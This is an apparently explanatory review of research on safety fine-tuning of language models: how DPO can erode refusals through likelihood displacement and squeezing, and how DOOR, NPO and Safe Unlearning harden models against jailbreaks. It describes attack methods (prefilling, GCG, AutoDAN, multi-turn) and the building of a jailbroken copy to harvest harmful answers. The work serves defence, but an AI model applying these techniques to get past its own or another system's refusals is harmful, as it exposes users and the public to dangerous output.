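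On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The common tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain these results, because the training did nothing to encourage helpful answers.

In one example, the prompt asks for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original replies refused and offered to help with something else. The reward model preferred the one beginning "I cannot write an email" to the one beginning "I can't help you". After training on such pairs, Llama wrote the email.

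For both models, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. To see which pairs lowered the refusal rate, Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals. Each kind lowered it about as much as the full dataset did. The results were similar with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function.

Aggressive training may partly explain the size of the drop. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that kept training stable, which was 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. They also used far fewer prompts than the 10,000 in Wang and colleagues' study. They don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

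### How both replies lose probability

DPO rewards only a wider gap in likelihood between the two replies, so its loss can fall while both become less likely. This is common when the replies are alike. The model computes both with the same parameters, so a change that makes "I can't help you with that" less likely also tends to make "I cannot help with that" less likely. DPO also pushes the chosen reply up, but that push may be too weak to offset the drop. Other replies must then gain probability. When the two replies are refusals, that probability can go to a harmful answer as well as to a third refusal, because the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

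Different pairs can also interfere with each other. Razin and colleagues show that a chosen reply loses more probability if it is the rejected reply to another prompt. This could easily happen with a model's own refusals, because many use the same stock phrases. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a broader form of interference, in which training on one pair changes the probability of replies with related meanings in other pairs.

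### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues also produced displacement with one-word replies. They asked models whether a statement was something the models would say. After a short round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps.

Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 across the eight stable runs. By step 25, though, most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no", which is a different token. With the same pair, Gemma-2B shifted toward "yes" or "Yeah" in only a few of its ten runs. When the two words had opposite meanings, such as "Yes" and "No", other spellings of the preferred word gained the most probability.

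The theory behind this result uses two kinds of vectors, or lists of numbers. The model turns the text so far into one vector, the hidden embedding, and every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, *W*. A token's logit is the inner product of the two, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", a training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction *W*<sub>No</sub> − *W*<sub>Never</sub>. Any other token *z* then gains or loses according to how well its vector matches that direction:

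$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = c\,\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle + k$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. At any moment in training, *c* is a positive number and *k* is the same for all the other tokens.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). The direction *W*<sub>No</sub> − *W*<sub>Never</sub> is (1, −1), so a step in that direction reduces emphasis but also increases agreement. The table shows one such step.

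| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The step increased the likelihood of "No" relative to "Never" from 17 times to about 126 times, which lowered the DPO loss, but "Yes" gained the most. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises "No" directly, so "No" loses probability only when that effect is too weak to offset the rest of the update.

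Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word loses more probability when its vector aligns more closely with the rejected word's, and when the vectors of other likely words align more closely with the difference between those two vectors. The proof assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, whereas a real model computes them with a shared network. It also describes only the change at a given moment in training, so it can't predict the model's final state.

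### CHES: a similarity score for training pairs

For longer replies, the hidden embeddings at each token also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let *H*<sub>w</sub> be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen reply, and *H*<sub>l</sub> the same sum for the rejected reply. The score is

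$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how strongly lowering the rejected reply's probability also lowers the chosen reply's, and the second estimates how strongly training directly raises the chosen reply's probability. For example, if *H*<sub>w</sub> is (2, 1), its squared length is 5. If the rejected reply's sum is (3, 1), the inner product is 7 and the score is 2, so the chosen reply will probably lose probability. If the rejected reply's sum is (0.5, 2) instead, the inner product is 3 and the score is −2, so the chosen reply will probably gain probability.

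The formula simplifies the theorem, which multiplies each pair of embeddings by its own coefficient. CHES sets all the coefficients to one, although only about 69% of them are positive in practice. It still worked well in tests on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Razin and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by CHES score, took a group of 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher the group's score, the more probability the chosen replies lost. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the losses.

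A long rejected reply tends to get a high CHES score because its sum has more terms, so for the refusal data Razin and colleagues divided each sum by the number of tokens in the reply. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

CHES would generally rank the closely matched pairs in Self-Reflective Detoxification as riskier than pairs of similar length with less in common. "They are lazy" and "They are busy" share all the text before the last word, so their hidden embeddings are identical and their CHES score is zero, while less similar pairs generally score below zero. But displacement is harmful only if the probability goes to worse replies. "Busy" and "lazy" differ partly in politeness, so other polite words may well gain probability, whereas the difference between two refusals may have nothing to do with safety.

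### Filtering and other remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, adding an SFT term that directly raises the chosen reply's probability, and replacing the model's own pairs with refusals and non-refusals written by other models and labeled by people. All three prevented the drop in refusals. The table shows the average change in the chosen replies' log-probability.

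| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| The same, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |

For a reply of 100 tokens, a change of −48.1 makes each token about 38% less likely on average.

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen replies still lost probability. Much of that probability must have gone to other refusals. A fall in the chosen replies' probability is therefore a warning sign, but developers also need to sample the model's replies and count the refusals to tell whether the model has become less safe.

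The filter kept about 18 of the 370 pairs. Keeping up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, worked equally well, but refusals fell again when more pairs remained. Training on 18 random pairs would show how much of the benefit came from training less. Less training probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would reduce the drop in refusals but wouldn't by itself raise them above their starting level. A simpler filter, which requires only the judge's labels, would keep every pair with one refusal and one non-refusal. The main experiment doesn't compare this filter with CHES.

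The comparison with human-labeled pairs is less informative, since training on those pairs used a learning rate one fifth as large. Razin and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, so the model with the highest refusal rate may not be the most useful.

Discarding most of the data could worsen results in general preference training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave better results than keeping half on both reported measures (8.13 compared with 6.16, and 13.91 compared with 11.93). Computing the CHES scores took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors. The paper argues for training on difficult pairs differently instead of discarding them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also separates out pairs whose replies differ little and handles them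 with an addition to existing methods.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way for penalties to strengthen the wrong reply, which they call the "squeezing effect". When training penalises a token that is already unlikely, the most likely token gains probability, often while all the others lose it.

Training on a correct token raises its logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. A penalty reverses this step. For a penalised token *y*, a step of size one changes the logits by

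$$\Delta s_y = p_y - 1, \qquad \Delta s_i = p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

where *p* is a token's current probability. The most likely token gets the largest boost. If the penalised token is rare, it has little probability to give up, so most of the gain comes from the other tokens.

The table reuses the four probabilities from the CRINGE example, but here the tokens are possible first words of a reply to a harmful request. "Sure" and "Absolutely" begin harmful answers, while "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" begin refusals.

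| First word | Before | After penalising "Absolutely" | After penalising "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.532 | 0.606 | 0.355 |
| Sorry | 0.323 | 0.298 | 0.474 |
| Unfortunately | 0.119 | 0.089 | 0.142 |
| Absolutely | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

Penalising "Absolutely" lowers that word's probability by 0.02 but raises the probability of "Sure" by 0.07. The chance of a refusal falls from 44% to 39%, so the model becomes less safe even though the training penalised a harmful opening. Penalising "Sure" instead raises the chance of a refusal to 62%.

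Ren and Sutherland prove that a penalty of this kind always lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most likely other token. Whether the remaining tokens rise or fall depends on the probabilities. The effect is stronger when the penalised token is less likely and when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The unlikelihood penalty largely avoids the problem because it shrinks as the unwanted token becomes rarer. DPO lacks this protection because it weights each pair by the gap between the replies, not by how likely the rejected reply is.

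The proof covers the penalty alone and assumes fixed hidden embeddings. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen reply can cancel the squeeze. At the first token, both replies follow the same prompt, so the changes to the other logits cancel and only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change, as in CRINGE. Once the replies diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different text, so the changes no longer cancel exactly.

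To look for the effect in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs written by people or other models. During DPO, the chosen replies, the rejected replies and paraphrases of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen replies rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The replies lost probability faster when the model had more SFT before DPO, presumably because SFT had already concentrated its predictions.

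These experiments show that a good deal of probability can move to the responses a model already considered most likely. In a safety setting, the result would depend on whether those responses were refusals, harmful answers or evasive replies. The experiments measured general preferences, so they don't show that squeezing makes models comply with harmful requests.

Ren and Sutherland reduced squeezing by running SFT on both the chosen and rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Applying this method to safety would mean first teaching the model to give harmful answers. Kim and Lee did something similar with their control token, which made their chatbot more toxic before preference training.

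### Later findings and fixes

In later experiments, the probability of the chosen reply also fell, but models did not always become less safe. In *Suan* (2026), training Gemma-2 for safety with DPO or its variant SafeDPO sharply lowered the probability of the chosen replies. Preference training still made harmful requests much less likely to succeed across the models in that study. This supports Razin and colleagues' distinction between harmless and harmful displacement.

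*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found squeezing in models that process both images and text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected replies to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO reduces the weight of these pairs, but often not enough to prevent the harm. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes scoring individual tokens, which could identify harmful ones before a training step and would be more precise than discarding whole pairs.

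Other fixes change the loss. *Suan* adds a term that keeps the model closer to the reference model, which prevented the sharp fall in the chosen replies' probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model, but its main training data was Reddit summaries, not harmful requests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely stopped the chosen replies from losing probability, but it did not test the same training without that term. Zhao and colleagues' safety loss also raises refusals directly.

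### When a model's own replies make good negatives

The squeezing effect is a reason to use a model's own replies as negative examples. A reply the model has just written is usually more likely than one from another source, so penalizing it does more to reduce the probability of replies the model is likely to give, and shifts less probability to its single most likely reply. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for why on-policy training works, but they tracked replies only during training on a fixed dataset.

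There is also some evidence for keeping the penalties on rejected replies. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's push toward chosen replies from its push away from rejected ones. The push away had little clear effect on familiar kinds of data, but later in training it influenced the model's behavior on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests this may help DPO generalise better than SFT. If that also holds for safety, dropping negative examples altogether could make a model less reliable on new kinds of harmful requests.

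A model's own replies are often too similar to each other, especially once the model is fairly safe. If 10% of its replies to a prompt are harmful, two independent samples will include one safe and one harmful reply only 18% of the time. Eight samples will include both kinds 57% of the time, and twenty will 88% of the time. Drawing more samples and skipping prompts that produce only refusals would avoid most of the pairs that caused problems for Razin and colleagues, while still using the model's own errors for training.

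For prompts that the model almost always refuses, even twenty samples may not include a harmful answer. Developers can induce one or take one from another model, which gives a clear contrast with the refusal. But the model being trained may assign that answer a very low probability, and penalising unlikely text makes squeezing worse.

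## DOOR: preference training, refusal training and suppression compared

Zhao and colleagues compared refusal training, DPO and NPO with a new method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which combines refusal training and NPO. The harmful answers they used came from a copy of the model tuned to comply with harmful requests. DOOR did better than DPO on seven of eight attack tests. Most of the improvement came from its refusal training, which taught the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer.

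### Harmful replies from a jailbroken copy

The experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, both of which already refuse many harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues made a copy that would comply by fine-tuning it on 110 harmful requests and their harmful answers. These came from HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 such requests in 11 categories.

This "jailbroken" copy then answered 220 requests from HEx-PHI and 180 from SORRY-Bench. The original model's answers to the same 400 requests supplied the refusals. The researchers read every pair and regenerated any reply that didn't fit its label. Wang and colleagues don't describe such a check for the pairs that gave them their worst results.

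The refusals are direct samples, and the harmful answers are induced. The copy began with the same parameters as the original, so its answers should resemble what the original would write if a jailbreak succeeded. But the copy may have learned the style of the 110 examples as well as compliance. The description of the data mentions only one jailbroken model. If Gemma and Llama were both trained on its answers, those answers were borrowed for one of them.

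Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training with harmful answers from an unrelated model. Their results therefore compare ways of using harmful answers, but provide little evidence about where the answers should come from.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

The crudest way to suppress a harmful answer is gradient ascent, which raises the SFT loss on that answer. The same penalty produces Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect.

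Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, one step of size one lowers the token's logit by 0.5. If the probability is only 0.001, the step lowers the logit by 0.999. Training therefore keeps making updates of nearly constant size against text that the model would almost never write. These updates also degrade the model's other output, because the same parameters produce it.

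Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show how quickly this happens. They study unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. They took a Llama 2 model trained on invented biographies of 200 authors and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They judged the result by statistically comparing the model's answers with those of a model that had never seen the biographies to be forgotten.

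When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step and then got much worse. The model's answers eventually turned into gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse". A developer would struggle to choose when to stop training, because the best step varied from task to task without a clear pattern.

### NPO's fading penalty

NPO is DPO with the chosen response deleted. For a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss is

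$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The ratio *r* compares the reply's current probability with its probability under the reference model. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

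At the start of training, *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. The weight falls towards zero as the reply becomes less likely. The table shows how fast it falls for a reply of 100 tokens.

| log *r* | Average fall in each token's probability | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| −50 | 39% | 0.013 | practically 0 |

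Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.5, so their penalty faded after a change one-fifth the size needed at 0.1. A β close to zero keeps the weight near 1 and turns NPO back into gradient ascent.

The penalty never disappears completely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting values in proportion to the number of training steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO therefore delays collapse for a very long time but does not strictly rule it out.

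In the unlearning experiments, Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining NPO with ordinary training on the biographies they wanted the model to keep. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only this method achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's usefulness. The ordinary training also improved forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suspect that it preserved the general form of an answer, so the penalty mainly affected the facts.

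The resulting model wrote fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. That counts as success in unlearning, but a safety developer wants the model to refuse, because a fluent answer with a few details changed might still help somebody commit a crime. No term in the NPO loss makes a refusal more likely.

*Simplicity Prevails* raises a different objection. Because NPO measures progress against the reference model, it can distribute training effort poorly across examples and does little to moderate the penalty early in training. In its formula, every reply starts with a weight of 1, even one the model would almost never give, so the first steps don't distinguish urgent problems from negligible ones. This matters for induced answers because some of them may already be very unlikely under the original model.

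### Refusing partway through a harmful answer

DOOR adds a refusal term to NPO. With *y<sub>s</sub>* as the safe reply and *y<sub>h</sub>* as the harmful one, which also takes the place of *y<sub>l</sub>* in the NPO term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(y_s \mid x,\, y_{h,<k}\right)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

The first term is SFT on a refusal that follows the opening tokens of the harmful answer, *y<sub>h,<k</sub>*. Training picks the length of this opening at random. If the harmful answer begins "Sure, the first step is to find", one training example might contain the request, then "Sure, the first step", and then the refusal, "I cannot help with that." The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to refuse from that point but isn't trained to write "Sure, the first step".

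Unlike ordinary refusal training, Zhao and colleagues' "robust refusal training" adjusts the model's predictions partway through a harmful answer. It uses each harmful answer as context, while NPO uses the same answer as a negative example.

To protect general ability, they also trained on 400 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

### Why DPO stops reinforcing the refusal

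DPO also trains on the safe and harmful replies, so it isn't obvious why a separate refusal term should help. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO stops strengthening the refusal too soon, because the weight of each pair depends only on the gap between the two replies:

$$\beta\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

If DPO widens the gap mainly by suppressing the harmful reply, this weight can become small while the refusal is still unlikely.

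In this argument, a single token with its own logit represents each reply. The model has already written the start of a harmful answer, and its next token can begin a refusal, continue the answer or do something else. The table shows what happens if DPO, with β at 0.5, raises the refusal's logit by 4.25 and lowers the harmful continuation's by the same amount, for a total gap of 8.5.

| Next token | Before training | After DPO |
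|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 0.1% | 39% |
| Continues the harmful answer | 90% | 7% |
| Anything else | 9.9% | 54% |

At this point, another DPO step of size one would raise the refusal's logit by only 0.007. The refusal term in DOOR would raise it by 0.61, because the refusal's probability is still 0.61 below 1. Much of the remaining probability is on "anything else", which might include other harmful continuations. DPO doesn't act on those tokens directly, but SFT lowers all their logits.

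The choice of β affects how serious this is. At a gap of 8.5, a pair has about 3% of its original weight when β is 0.5 and 60% when β is 0.1. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, so a smaller β might have made DPO more competitive.

The one-token simplification also leaves out a way that DPO can make the refusal less likely. If each reply had one logit that could move freely, DPO would always make the refusal more likely, as it does in the table. But when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of the training refusals after a harmful opening in real models, it was lower after DPO than in the original model. This looks like likelihood displacement. The gradient argument can explain why DPO stops raising the refusal's probability, but not why that probability fell.

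DPO and NPO mostly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, while robust refusal training changed them more evenly across the first 20 tokens. This is expected, because robust refusal training trains the model to start refusing at different points in a reply.

### Weighting the important words

A refusal contains many words that have little to do with refusing. In "I cannot help with that", the word "cannot" does most of the work after a harmful opening, while "with" and "that" could appear in any reply. SFT trains on all of them equally. W-DOOR, the weighted version of DOOR, multiplies each token's part of the refusal loss by

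$$w_t = \left(\frac{p_{\text{DPO}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here *p*<sub>DPO</sub> is the probability that a model already trained with DPO on the same data gives the token, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the token's probability under the reference model. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text before the token, including any harmful opening. W-DOOR gives more weight to tokens that DPO made much more likely, on the assumption that they are important for safety. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights vary. In the main experiment τ is 5, so a token that DPO made 100 times as likely gets a weight of 2.5, and one that DPO made a tenth as likely gets 0.63.

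A DPO model could provide the weights, even though it was worse at refusing and the purpose is to improve on DPO, because the weights need only roughly indicate which words matter. Zhao and colleagues found that words such as "cannot" received high weights when they followed a harmful opening, though some of the weights were noisy. Without harmful openings in the data, most of the emphasis fell on words with no clear connection to safety.

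They also suggest that the weights prevent the two parts of the loss from working against each other. Refusals and harmful answers share many ordinary words, so full-strength SFT on "with" might undo some of NPO's effect on a harmful answer containing "with". W-DOOR did lower the probability of harmful text deeper into an answer than DOOR did. It also requires a complete DPO run before the main training begins. Other formulas for the weights gave similar results, so the exact function doesn't seem important.

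### Results by type of attack

Zhao and colleagues tested three broad types of attack:

- **Prefilling** forces the reply to begin with part of a harmful answer.
- **Optimised prompts** add text that a search program has found to make compliance more likely. GCG adds strings that usually look like nonsense, while AutoDAN writes readable text.
- **Multi-turn attacks** start with questions that seem innocent and become more harmful over as many as ten turns.

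GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was harmful. In the table, "refusal training" means robust refusal training. The DPO models were also trained on refusals that follow harmful openings. The attack columns show attack success rates, and the HellaSwag column shows accuracy.

| Model and training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
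| Gemma, refusal training | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemma, DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| Gemma, DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemma, W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 34.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama, original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| Llama, refusal training | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| Llama, DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
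| Llama, DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

NPO alone was about as vulnerable to prefilling as DPO. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer evidently did not teach the models to refuse once an attacker had written the start of that answer.

Robust refusal training produced nearly all of the protection against prefilling. For Llama, it lowered the ASR by 47.6 points, while NPO and the token weights together lowered it by another 3.7. For Gemma, the figures were 33.6 and 0.5. This protection depended on the harmful openings. Every method that Zhao and colleagues tested both with and without the openings did better with them, although DPO gained less than refusal training did.

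Prefilling is also the attack that most resembles the training, so a large improvement there is unsurprising. Suppression contributed more against GCG, where adding NPO to refusal training lowered the ASR by five points in both models. For Gemma, that was a larger reduction than refusal training achieved alone. Against AutoDAN, NPO lowered Llama's ASR by about four points but made almost no difference to Gemma, which was already nearly safe.

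The researchers optimised the GCG and AutoDAN prompts against the original models and then reused them on the trained ones. An attacker with access to a trained model could optimise new prompts against it, and would probably succeed more often.

Only W-DOOR on Gemma did well against multi-turn attacks, cutting the ASR from 55.4% to 34.7%. Each model was tested on only about 100 conversations, so differences of a few points mean little. The 18-point gap between DOOR and W-DOOR on Gemma is less likely to be noise, but on Llama the gap was only four points. Zhao and colleagues think W-DOOR's weighting helps the model refuse after a longer stretch of harmful text. They also point out that the training data contained no multi-turn conversations, so adding some is an obvious next step.

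### Does resistance to prefilling predict general safety?

Zhao and colleagues treat the prefilling ASR as a reliable guide to how safe a model is overall. Among their own methods, this is roughly true for Llama but less so for Gemma, where DPO did worse than refusal training against prefilling but better against multi-turn attacks.

A different kind of defence fits the claim even less well. Representation rerouting trains a model so that its internal activations change course when they begin to resemble those that accompany harmful text. Zhao and colleagues tested a public Llama-3-8B model trained in this way:

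| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Representation rerouting was ten times as vulnerable to prefilling as W-DOOR but safer on the other three tests. Its training data imitated HarmBench, the source of the GCG and AutoDAN requests, which gave it an advantage on those two tests. That doesn't explain its lead on the multi-turn test, which used requests from SORRY-Bench. Resistance to prefilling seems to be one part of safety that a developer can train fairly directly, and testing it shouldn't replace testing the other parts.

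### What the methods cost in general ability

Gradient ascent damaged general ability the most, with large drops on both HellaSwag and MMLU. This matches Zhang and colleagues' unlearning experiments, and Zhao and colleagues advise against using plain gradient ascent for safety.

DPO caused the next largest loss of ability, but only on Gemma, the smaller model. Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy fell by 5.8 points with DPO and by about three with DOOR or W-DOOR. On Llama, no method in the main table lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that W-DOOR preserves ability best. Llama's HellaSwag score supports this, but Gemma scored slightly higher with refusal training alone (51.3%) than with W-DOOR (50.7%).

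The models trained for ten passes through the data, and most of the gain in safety came in the first. General ability usually dropped during that pass and then recovered, probably because the ordinary Alpaca examples had more influence once the safety loss was low. With DPO, however, further training tended to reduce ability more. A developer using DPO on a dataset this small therefore has good reason to stop early, while one using refusal training risks less by continuing.

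### An unreliable measure of over-refusal

Zhao and colleagues used XSTest to measure over-refusal. They report these refusal rates:

| Training | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2% | 40.9% |
| Refusal training | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 44.0% | 44.0% |

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested the same two original models on 100 harmless XSTest prompts and found that Gemma refused 2% and Llama 5%. These rates are far below the two in five harmless requests that the models appear to refuse here, a rate that would make them nearly unusable.

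The rates are probably higher because they include refusals of harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues say they used 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Some of the reported rates, such as 42.2%, can't come from a whole number of refusals out of 250 or 350, even after rounding, but every rate in the table is possible with all 450 prompts.

If the score covers all 450 prompts, the original Gemma refused 190 of them, and most or all of those refusals may have been correct. The Llama model trained with DPO refused 205, five more than the number of unsafe prompts, so it refused at least five safe ones. For the other models, a higher score could mean more over-refusal, more correct refusals or both. W-DOOR added eight refusals on Gemma and 14 on Llama, but the totals don't show whether those were for safe or unsafe prompts.

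The same doubt applies to the finding that longer training reduced over-refusal. Separate counts for the safe and unsafe prompts would settle both questions without new training.

W-DOOR may cause some over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues note that a randomly chosen opening may be too short to contain anything harmful. If the opening is only "Sure, the", the model learns to switch to a refusal after words that begin many good answers, and W-DOOR puts extra weight on that switch. Choosing openings that a classifier labels harmful might reduce the problem.

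Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retested W-DOOR and two other fine-tuning defences and found that protection varied across attacks. W-DOOR made Gemma only modestly safer, while the model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 9%.

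## Safe Unlearning: how far suppressing a few harmful answers carries

In *Safe Unlearning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on 100 harmful questions and tested it on different ones disguised with jailbreaks. Refusal training alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 69%, and adding a penalty on harmful answers cut it to 4%. Suppressing harmful answers thus provided most of the protection, whereas in the DOOR experiments refusal training did.

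*From Theft to Bomb-Making*, a later revision of the Safe Unlearning paper, uses newer models. Its title refers to what it calls the "ripple effect", in which a model trained not to explain theft also becomes less likely to explain bomb-making, even if no training example mentions bombs.

### Three losses

Safe Unlearning adds three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_g + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

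The last term, *L<sub>h</sub>*, suppresses harmful answers and is the same as the NPO loss apart from a constant. *L<sub>s</sub>* trains the model to refuse the same questions, and *L<sub>g</sub>* is ordinary training on good answers to harmless questions. The constants γ and α set the weights.

In the first version of the experiment, the questions came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. An uncensored variant of Llama 3 wrote 20 answers to each question, and Zhang and colleagues kept the five whose wording overlapped least. ChatGPT wrote one refusal per question, and GPT-4 had written the answers to 500 ordinary questions. None of the training questions contained a jailbreak. In the revised version, the 100 questions came from HarmBench, but the harmful answers came from the same uncensored model.

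Zhang and colleagues suspect that a shortage of harmful samples left Llama 2 Chat vulnerable to jailbreaks. Meta trained it on about 100,000 safety examples before the reinforcement learning stage, so the model may have written few harmful answers for that stage to penalise.

Both of the other losses were necessary. Without the refusals, Llama 3.1 and Mistral answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition, such as the word "user" over and over. Without the ordinary examples, Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 3.23, but its MMLU score dropped by only about one point, so checking MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

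### Results on unseen questions

The first version tested two chatbots with weak safety training, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. The table covers 100 questions that were not in the training data, each combined with 20 jailbreak prompts. The safety classifier ShieldLM judged the answers. The third column shows the share of questions that drew an unsafe answer at least once, with or without a jailbreak. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers over an older OpenAI model's on ordinary questions.

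| Model and training | ASR with jailbreaks | Questions with any unsafe answer | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, original | 82.6% | 100% | 8.0% | 58% |
| Vicuna, SFT | 68.6% | 100% | 30.0% | 68% |
| Vicuna, DPO | 11.9% | 87% | 37.2% | 69% |
| Vicuna, Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 45% | 24.0% | 68% |
| Mistral, original | 79.8% | 100% | 3.6% | 94% |
| Mistral, SFT | 38.5% | 100% | 26.4% | 90% |
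| Mistral, DPO | 14.5% | 88% | 13.2% | 88% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 6.9% | 70% | 19.6% | 90% |

SFT here means Safe Unlearning without the suppression term *L<sub>h</sub>*, so the gap between the two directly measures what suppression adds. Suppression lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 64 points on Vicuna and 32 on Mistral, with no change in the win rate. Results were similar on a second set of 217 unseen questions.

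Over-refusal rose sharply with every method, but suppression doesn't seem to be the cause, because SFT alone raised it more. DPO gave the highest rate on Vicuna and the lowest of the three on Mistral.

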